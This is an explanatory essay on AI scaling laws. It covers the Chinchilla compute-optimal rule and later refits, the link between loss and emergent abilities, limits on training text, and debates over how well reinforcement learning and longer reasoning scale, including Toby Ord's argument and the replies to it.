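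Kaplan and colleagues' advice to grow models faster than their data was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. It should shrink during a run and reach its minimum near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and estimated the results of short training from the middle of long runs, when the learning rate was still high. This made short training look worse than it was and contributed to their conclusion.

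To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was over seven points higher than Gopher's score, and none of the gain came from using more compute.

### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that most later work uses:

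L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word of a text isn't always predictable. A/N<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from the limited training text. Researchers estimate the constants A and B and the exponents α and β from the experiments. A larger exponent makes its term shrink faster as N or D grows.

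More compute can reduce only the two terms after E, so L − E is called the reducible loss. How fast it falls depends on how the developer splits the budget. With C fixed, a larger model leaves fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Putting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split:

αA/N<sup>α</sup> = βB/D<sup>β</sup>

Together with C = 6ND, this means that N should grow in proportion to C<sup>β/(α+β)</sup> and D in proportion to C<sup>α/(α+β)</sup>. Raising N to the power −α then makes the size term proportional to C<sup>−αβ/(α+β)</sup>. Raising D to the power −β gives the data term exactly the same exponent. The two terms therefore shrink together, and

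L − E = K × C<sup>−γ</sup>, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

and K is a constant. The fit by Hoffmann and colleagues has α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which makes γ about 0.155. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.155</sup>, or 0.70, and so removes about 30% of it.

These constants turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Their paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which noticeably distorted its predictions. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants are consistent with 20, the ratio used for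 Chinchilla and roughly what the paper's other two methods gave.

The corrected exponents are α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so γ rises to about 0.178 and ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. But the correction also raises the irreducible loss, E, from 1.69 to 1.82. At Chinchilla's scale, the reducible loss is about 0.22 with the published constants and about 0.16 with the corrected ones. The next tenfold increase in compute would therefore lower the loss by about 0.07 with the published constants and about 0.05 with the corrected ones.

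A drop of 0.05 takes the total loss from about 1.97 to 1.92, which is less than 3%. The model then gives each correct token about 5% more probability on average. This compounds over a passage of 100 tokens, so the model assigns the actual text about 200 times as much probability as before. The next tenfold increase would take ten times as much compute as the last one and lower the loss by only about 0.035. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the lower loss lets a model do.

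### How far the curve can be trusted

Later work has mostly confirmed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the model sizes reported in the original paper differed by as much as 15% from the sizes implied by its descriptions of the networks. They refitted the formula with three versions of the sizes and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

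Long extrapolations are much less reliable. The largest training runs have probably used over 170 times Chinchilla's compute, and Chinchilla was far larger than the models used to derive the formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training results from earlier papers and looked for curves that fitted them at least as well as the curve produced by the standard method. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

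Part of this spread comes from imperfect fitting, which better software can fix. But in an artificial dataset, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of 75. This can happen because, over the range that researchers have measured, a curve that approaches a high E quickly can look almost the same as one that approaches a low E slowly. All of these curves slope downwards, so the result doesn't undermine the claim that more compute lowers the loss. But if someone uses small experiments to forecast the compute needed to reach a particular loss, the forecast could be wrong by a factor of 100.

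Experiments can also make extra compute look more valuable than it is if researchers try too few training settings. *Scaling laws* fitted to very small models have a poor reputation, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, think this is because small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate, even for models of 4 million parameters. Larger models were less sensitive, and the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million. Trying too few combinations therefore worsens the results of small models most.

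Hoffmann and colleagues also used fixed-compute comparisons, in which researchers train models of several sizes with the same compute, fit a parabola to the losses and take its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds that this method has systematic errors and that poorly chosen experiments cause errors in extrapolation.

Developers also have good reasons to depart from 20 tokens per parameter. The rule gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it leaves out the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers train small models on far more text than the rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that a cheaper model can make more attempts at each question, and that developers should account for this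 benefit when choosing a model's size. Such a model may be the better product even though a larger model trained with the same compute would have a lower loss.

### From loss to ability

When people said in late 2024 that scaling had hit a wall, some may have meant that loss had stopped following the predicted curve, and others that new models felt less impressive than the previous ones. These are separate problems, because loss can keep falling as predicted while an ability that buyers care about doesn't improve.

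In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that small models lack and larger ones have. They call these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and then improved sharply. On six tasks with this kind of jump, Wei and colleagues found that the models' loss on the correct answers fell steadily even while their scores stayed near chance.

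One of their cases bears on the argument about missing ingredients. In the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the network's design or its training objective and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's compute. That doesn't show that every missing ability will arrive with scale, but PaLM improved on GPT-3's result without the change that experts had reasonably proposed.

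Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in capability come from the scoring method, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the score counts only fully correct answers. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve about 0.1% of the problems. If its success on each step rises to 80%, it will solve 11%, and at 95% it will solve 60%. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the underlying skill improves steadily. A score that gave credit for each step would show that steady progress.

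Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and found it incomplete, because some jumps occur on tasks where the model only has to choose from a list. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested it more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared each model's scores with its loss. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese counterpart of each), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when the team scored MMLU by the probability the model gave to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong.

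But changing the test format can smooth out much of the irregularity. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, listed the answer options as usual but measured the probability of the whole written answer rather than only its letter. Compute explained 61% of the variation in the models' loss on MMLU with this method, compared with 28% with the usual one, and the models' best accuracy was almost the same. So at least some of the apparent suddenness of gains on MMLU came from the test's format. Some tasks do have real thresholds, however. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty, regardless of the scoring method.

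Both sides of this dispute expect abilities to improve with more compute, but they disagree about how much warning there will be. If some thresholds are real, a flat score is weak evidence that scaling has stopped working on a task, since scores would also be flat just below a threshold.

### Predicting test scores

If loss and ability are linked, researchers should be able to forecast a large model's test scores from small ones. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, did so at Apple with 130 training runs. They skipped loss altogether and fitted a formula to accuracy Q:

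−log Q = A/C<sup>α</sup>

The constants A and α differ from test to test. Suppose that ten times the compute halves −log Q on some test. Halving the logarithm of Q means taking the square root of Q, so a model that starts at 6% would go to 25%, then 50%, 71% and 84% with each tenfold increase. The gains grow at first and then shrink under the same formula, so someone who saw only one step could mistake it for the start of a takeoff or a sign that scaling was running out.

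Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and used it to predict the test scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve tests was about two percentage points. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and nearly six points on GSM8K.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement in scores as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, went up and down, or got worse.

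The two results conflict less than they appear to. Krajewski and colleagues used popular tests and fitted their curve only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. Lourie and colleagues included many tasks on which the models may have been too small to show a trend. For example, they found that one set of models showed no trend on a reading test called BoolQ, but a set that covered a wider range of losses did. Scores seem to be predictable over modest increases in compute once a model has begun to do a task. Better forecasting methods help a little. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores from the early part of a training run, and its average error across 66 tasks was about two points, 44% lower than that of a standard formula. Prediction is harder for the most capable models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*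 (2026) cites an argument by Schaeffer and others that accuracy is a poor guide because it records only whether the model ranked the right answer first, which discards much of the information in the model's probabilities.

The link between loss and ability also depends on the training text. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two different collections of web text. One collection seemed better for answering questions in a conversation when they measured loss on web pages, but the other seemed better when they measured loss on computer code. Lower loss is therefore good evidence that one model is more able than another only if both learned from the same data.

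Pretraining loss is also a poor predictor of what later training will add. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of released models by the compute used to pretrain their base models. On knowledge tests, base models scored close to the best models with the same pretraining compute. They scored far below them on hard mathematics, where the best scores for a given amount of pretraining kept rising from one period to the next.

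### Some subjects gain more than others

A loss averaged over all kinds of text can hide large differences between kinds. Held and colleagues trained 255 models, with 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP each, and tracked the ratio between the losses on two kinds of text. If both losses follow power laws, their ratio does too, and its exponent shows whether the gap between the losses closes or widens as compute grows.

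In the academic subjects of MMLU, the gaps narrowed as models grew. Among models trained on a collection of openly licensed text, the smallest did 29% worse in the humanities than in science and mathematics, while the largest were within 5%. Among models trained on filtered web pages, the gap narrowed less, from 21% to 12%, perhaps because the web contains less high-quality writing on law and philosophy.

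Varieties of English followed a different pattern. Models improved on all of them, but Canadian English slowly caught up with American English while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind. Varieties with more speakers online gained more from compute. Increasing model size caused these shifts. When the team kept model size fixed and added only training text, all the varieties improved together and the gaps stayed the same.

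The effects are small, usually less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the largest of these models used a millionth of the compute of today's largest runs. The pattern is still relevant to Todd's pessimistic case, since long, messy work rarely appears in the training data. If skills behave like varieties of English, average loss could fall as predicted while performance on the rarest kinds of work lags further behind.

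### Methods that need scale to pay off

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher because of a better method, since both used the same compute. But the formula implies that this method saves a larger share of compute at larger scales. Suppose a developer always trains on 300 billion tokens, as Gopher's did, and puts all extra compute into larger models. With the corrected constants, a developer who balances model size and the amount of text can reach the same loss with less compute. The saving is only about 3% at 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a tenth of Gopher's compute. The balanced run needs half as much compute as the unbalanced one at Gopher's scale, an eighth at ten times that scale, and a fiftieth at a hundred times. The last two figures are extrapolations, but the saving grows because the fixed amount of text limits larger models more.

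*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* counted this change in balance, along with the move to transformers, among the improvements whose value grows with scale. Wei and colleagues list others. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering a mathematics problem helped only models trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or more. Further training on tasks phrased as instructions made models trained with 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP or less worse at new tasks, but helped at 10<sup>23</sup>. These thresholds can change, and another team soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions. Still, a laboratory that had tried either method only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it.

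Some gains in AI capability can't be credited to compute or to new methods alone, because they require both. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025, and a better one with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and new methods in 2026. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the new methods seem to have made training 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tries the new methods at the 2025 scale, it might find that they do only as well as the old methods with 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a gain of 2.5 times. The remaining factor of 1.3 needed both the new methods and the extra compute.

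Davidson thinks the distortion is small when companies measure their progress every few months, because compute doesn't grow much in that time. The growing advantage of balanced training suggests that the distortion could be very large over a decade. Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore probably understate how much compute contributes.

### Running out of text

In balanced scaling, the amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, because at 20 tokens per parameter, C = 6ND becomes C = 0.3D<sup>2</sup>. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, 13 times what Chinchilla used, and one of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP needs about 180 trillion. The same equation can be used to calculate the limit on balanced training from any estimate of the text supply. If developers could find 100 trillion usable tokens, for example, they could scale up to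 about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before running short. A developer who wanted a small, cheap model and used 200 tokens per parameter would use up the same text at a tenth of that compute.

Progress wouldn't stop there, because the developer could still reduce the size term by making the model larger. With the corrected constants, that term makes up about 51% of the reducible loss in a balanced run. The table gives the share of the reducible loss that extra compute removes, starting from a balanced run.

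| Increase in compute | Text grows too | No more text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 34% | 28% |
| 100 times | 56% | 41% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 47% |

The first tenfold increase in compute after the text runs out helps nearly as much as usual, but by the third, more compute adds very little. A shortage of text would therefore look like a gradual slowdown over several generations of models, and the early part would be easy to miss. The table assumes that the model trains on each token once and that the formula still holds at these sizes.

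Developers can also train on the same text more than once. However, Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model grows and its data doesn't, it starts to overfit, meaning that it learns the peculiarities of its training text and does worse on new text. They estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) studies how much further compute can lower the loss when the text is fixed. It converts each token derived from existing text into an equivalent amount of fresh text, and with this adjustment the results fit the ordinary scaling curve. If a second pass were worth 80% as much as fresh text, it would cut the data term by about 19%, compared with 22% from doubling the amount of fresh text. How long this can continue depends on the value of further passes, and the study finds that the data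 or the size of the model, rather than compute, eventually limits the result.

Synthetic text, written by a model, is another way to stretch the supply of training text. Held and colleagues trained models on three collections of text, one of which combined web pages with synthetic rewordings of them. For models trained on this mixture, loss on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU fell smoothly from 2.45 at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP to 1.56 at 10<sup>20</sup>. The models learned well from partly synthetic text, but real text wasn't scarce at that scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether synthetic text would be enough if real text ran short.

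Besiroglu and colleagues mention an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek in which models trained on higher-quality data needed fewer tokens per parameter. This fits Epoch AI's view that recent gains probably came from better data. A developer that is short of text can use compute to filter and rewrite what it has, and the FLOP count of the final training run won't include that compute.

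## Experiments with reinforcement learning and thinking time

A shortage of text affects reinforcement learning much less than pretraining, because the model produces most of its training material itself by attempting tasks. Developers still need problems for the model to attempt and a reliable way to check its answers.

### How a model learns from checkable tasks

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a base model on reasoning problems with known answers. The researchers told the model to write out its reasoning before answering, but gave it no examples of good reasoning.

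In this kind of training, the model attempts each problem several times, say 16. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives the attempt 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The training software adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. The updated model then attempts the next batch of problems. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

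The program checks only the response's layout and final answer. If the model happens to recheck a step and catches a mistake, that attempt is more likely to end in the right answer, so the next adjustment makes rechecking more common. The same goes for abandoning an approach that isn't working. These habits use tokens, so responses get longer even though length isn't rewarded. In DeepSeek's run, responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model's score on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

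A base model can also write out its steps, but pretraining does not specifically reward it for using a very long chain of reasoning well. Reinforcement learning therefore both improves the answers a model gives at a fixed length and teaches it to benefit from extra length, which uses more compute on every question.

### The two curves for o1

*Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, had provided evidence of both effects. One chart plots the model's AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and another plots it against the compute used to answer. Compute is on a logarithmic scale in both charts, and the results in each lie close to a straight line, so every tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points.

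The announcement also gives scores for another way of using compute, letting the model attempt each problem many times. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the problems, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a trained scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. On problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra programming practice scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, with 10,000. Extra attempts are especially useful there because the contest's own tests identify the correct program.

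Each chart shows how a single system's score changes with compute, so it is closer to an experiment than a comparison of different models would be. But the charts cover one exam, and OpenAI chose what to publish and left the numbers off the compute axes. Although the charts are now old, much of the later argument about reinforcement learning depends on their slopes.

### Whether the gains level off

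The straight lines must flatten as scores near 100%. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure where the line bends. Their experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one specialised chip). Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of these problems out of training and used them to test the model during training.

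They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub>/C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, and R<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs.

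In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for the team's best training recipe, ScaleRL. With B = 2, a model has made 10% of its possible gain at a third of C<sub>mid</sub>, 50% at C<sub>mid</sub>, 90% at three times C<sub>mid</sub> and 99% at ten times. Nearly all the improvement comes within a thirtyfold range of compute, and another tenfold increase adds almost nothing.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, and it closely predicted the results of the second 50,000. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that researchers use such a curve to pick the run that will gain the last few percentage points if they let it continue, whereas they use pretraining scaling laws to plan a new, larger model. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains the plateau as the point where training settles.

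The gains level off for one model practising on one set of problems, but the researchers raised the ceiling by changing the method. Some of the changes needed little extra compute. For example, the chips that generate attempts and the chips that adjust the weights compute slightly different probabilities, and using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. That fix mattered much less when combined with the team's other improvements. Several of the changes used more compute: a larger batch of problems for each adjustment, longer chains of reasoning (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000), and a larger model. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

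Some of these choices look bad in small experiments, as do the pretraining methods whose value grows with scale. Short chains and small batches did better than longer chains and larger batches at first, but worse later.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how reinforcement learning depends on pretraining. They used chess because the same study with large language models would cost too much. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

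Before the scores approached their ceiling, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a fixed amount to the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first attempt. That fits Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve, which is nearly straight in the middle on a logarithmic scale. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games also improved faster. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same two patterns in mathematics when the team compared versions pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. As the budget grew, it was best to increase both kinds of training but give reinforcement learning a larger share, which rose from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

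The chess experiments also address a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new. Some researchers had found that a base model solves as many problems as its trained version if both get enough attempts, which suggests that training only makes the model choose its good answers more often. Shen and colleagues found some support for this. Reinforcement learning clearly raised first-attempt scores, but for the larger models it barely changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also made wrong moves more likely. All of these models used about a millionth or less of the compute behind today's largest systems, where the balance of these effects could be quite different.

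Smooth scaling curves also depend on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents, rather than language models, in two games called Starpilot and Craftax. The agents' average game score was hard to extrapolate. Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, were much more predictable when calculated by comparing pairs of agents on the same game levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that advantage beats the other about four times in five. The trend held for compute increases of up to a hundredfold, but over part of the range in Craftax the best model size fell as compute rose. They conclude that a scaling law need not exist for every environment.

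### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

Toby Ord, who had objected that steady gains need exponentially more compute, thinks reinforcement learning makes this problem worse. His theoretical argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) concerns how much a model can learn from each token.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction after every token. Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information at the start of training and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, the model may generate a whole chain of reasoning before it gets a single right-or-wrong signal. That signal provides at most one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. It provides about 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and about 0.08 bits at 99%.

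Based on DeepSeek's published figures, Ord estimates that the reasoning chains used to train models like o1 are more than 10,000 tokens long, so reinforcement learning yields less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which would make pretraining roughly three million times as informative per token. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) adds that writing tokens is considerably more expensive than reading them because the chips spend much of their time moving data from memory.

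These figures are limits on what a model could learn, and Ord qualifies them. Developers can award partial credit, which carries more information. Some bits are also far more useful than others. For example, a mathematician cares more about whether a proof works than about the exact wording of a website comment, and pretraining uses compute on both.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord compares the slopes of OpenAI's two o1 charts, which each cover about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, extra compute for answering questions (inference) raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while extra compute for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. A later OpenAI chart covers a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute across o1 and its successor o3, over which scores rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord concludes that matching the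 benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. He rounds up somewhat, since a 60-point gain at the slopes of those charts would take about 4,000 to 7,000 times more.

Ord then tries to compare the gains from reinforcement learning with the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute helps about as much as 100 times more training compute. Ord combines this with his own rule and concludes that reinforcement learning would need a million times more compute to deliver one such jump. This is the weakest of his numbers because it multiplies two rough conversions, and one of the earlier estimates comes from a program that plays board games.

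Developers could nevertheless scale up reinforcement learning at first without adding much to total training compute, because they had been using so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. Once the two are equal, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought in October 2025 that xAI had already reached that point with Grok 4 and that other leading companies were close to it.

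### How much came from longer reasoning

Ord also tried to separate the two ways reinforcement learning helps. He used results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and an earlier model he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how well the reasoning model would do with chains of thought no longer than the earlier model's, and attributed the rest of its improvement to longer chains.

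| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest problems in MATH | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two researchers at Epoch AI had used the same data and attributed the gains about equally to training and thinking time. To isolate the effect of training, they had used the reasoning model with its thinking turned off, but even in that mode its answers were about twice as long as the earlier model's. Ord's method corrects for this, but it still relies on one pair of models and on a guess about how they are related.

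The table is a good guide to who pays for the improvement, since the gain in the third column adds to the cost of every question, but it is a worse guide to what caused the improvement. The earlier model probably couldn't have gained 45 points just by writing 30 times as much, because it hadn't learned to use the extra length. Most of the improvement needed both the training and the longer chains of thought, so any split of the gain between them is partly arbitrary.

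### Replies to Ord

One commenter pointed out that Ord's theory doesn't fully explain his evidence. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but keep the same slope. Ord's evidence is that the slope is shallower, which low information per token can explain only if the information keeps falling as training continues.

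Ord accepted this and suggested how it might happen. In DeepSeek's run, responses grew by about one token per training step, from roughly 500 tokens to 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps n, total compute grows with n<sup>2</sup>. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, and a score that rises with the logarithm of n gains half as much as it would if responses stayed the same length. That could account for one halving of the slope, and it suggests that limiting response length during training might help. Khatri and colleagues limited it, and their curve still flattened as the model approached its ceiling, so growing length can't be the only cause of diminishing returns.

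The same critic thought a shortage of good problems was making the slope look worse than it had to be. Companies had increased compute much faster than the supply of tasks, so models were training on too narrow a range of problems. The critic guessed that if companies expanded both together, 100 times more pretraining might produce the same gain as 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, which is still a poor rate but far better than needing a million times more.

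Tasks are expensive to make. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that an imitation website on which a model can practise using a browser often costs about $20,000, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Programming tasks are easier to produce in bulk. One automated project produced 21,336 usable tasks from 450,000 proposed code changes to public software. Models can also reuse problems. In an earlier study described in *Learning from Less* (2026), using each problem up to 25 times worked nearly as well as having new ones for models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

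Kourabi and Patel are much more optimistic than Ord. They say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from later training and more reinforcement learning. This supports the broad returns premise without contradicting Ord, who agrees that the early gains were large but expects them to become too expensive to repeat. Their figures suggest that reinforcement learning stayed cheap to scale up for longer at some companies. Google probably used less than 5% as much compute on later training as on pretraining for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Chinese developer Qwen was at around 5% in January 2026. At 5%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total cost of training by only 43%.

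A further reply is that developers use reinforcement learning for skills that pretraining can't easily teach, such as operating software over many steps. If pretraining can't substitute for it, it matters less that reinforcement learning needs more compute for the same gain. Ord also suspects that reinforcement learning improves the tasks developers choose but brings fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did. DeepSeek's results give this some support. One stage of training, mostly on reasoning, raised the AIME score from 59% to 74%, but a measure of how often people would prefer the model's general answers rose only from 50% to 56%.

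Ord's evidence ends with GPT-5, released in August 2025, and nearly all of it comes from a few charts published by the companies selling the models. It makes a good case that reinforcement learning has steeply diminishing returns on a fixed set of tests, but it can't establish that training compute has stopped being useful, partly because more pretraining also makes reinforcement learning work better, as the chess experiments showed.

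### Thinking for longer than in training

If most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, it matters how far a model can keep benefiting from extra length. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. A model trained with reasoning chains of up to 100,000 tokens might improve up to that length and then stop, or it might continue to improve at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls improvement beyond the training length "compute extrapolation".

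He sets the boundary at N FLOP per task, where 99% of training compute went to tasks that each used no more than N, so that one unusually long training task doesn't change the classification. Compute extrapolation means that performance continues to rise when the model uses more than N on a task. Its ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. Its slope is the gain beyond N divided by the gain that the earlier trend predicts. For example, if the trend predicts 30 more points for a hundredfold increase beyond N and the model gains 15, the slope is 0.5.

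Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could benefit only from lengths of thinking they had seen in training. He believes that companies began to master extrapolation beyond those lengths during the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields. Extrapolation should be easiest in mathematics and computer security, where a model can check whether it is making progress. Outsiders can't measure extrapolation directly, because companies don't publish how much compute their models used on each training task.

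Ord's argument would be considerably weaker if models extrapolated well from shorter tasks to longer ones. Much of the inefficiency he describes comes from training on very long attempts that are each graded only once, at the end. A developer could instead train on shorter tasks, which yield more information per token, and have the model produce very long chains of reasoning only when someone needs them. The user would still pay for those chains.

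A model can also work longer by spending hours writing programs, running them and revising the results. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) analysed 71 such tasks from two collections, AutoLab and EdgeBench. The tasks include speeding up software, developing machine-learning models, writing formal mathematical proofs and playing games. The study covers ten model versions, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with four or five models in each of ten task categories.

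The researchers recorded the best verified result each model had reached at several points in its run. They then fitted a curve in which each doubling of time multiplies the odds of the score by a fixed amount, so gains shrink as the score nears its maximum. The curve also accounts for each model's results on 29 other tests. When the researchers fitted it to the earlier part of the runs, it predicted the rest with a typical error of 2.3 points. Assuming no further improvement gave an error of 3.1 points, so the forecast was accurate partly because scores did not change much.

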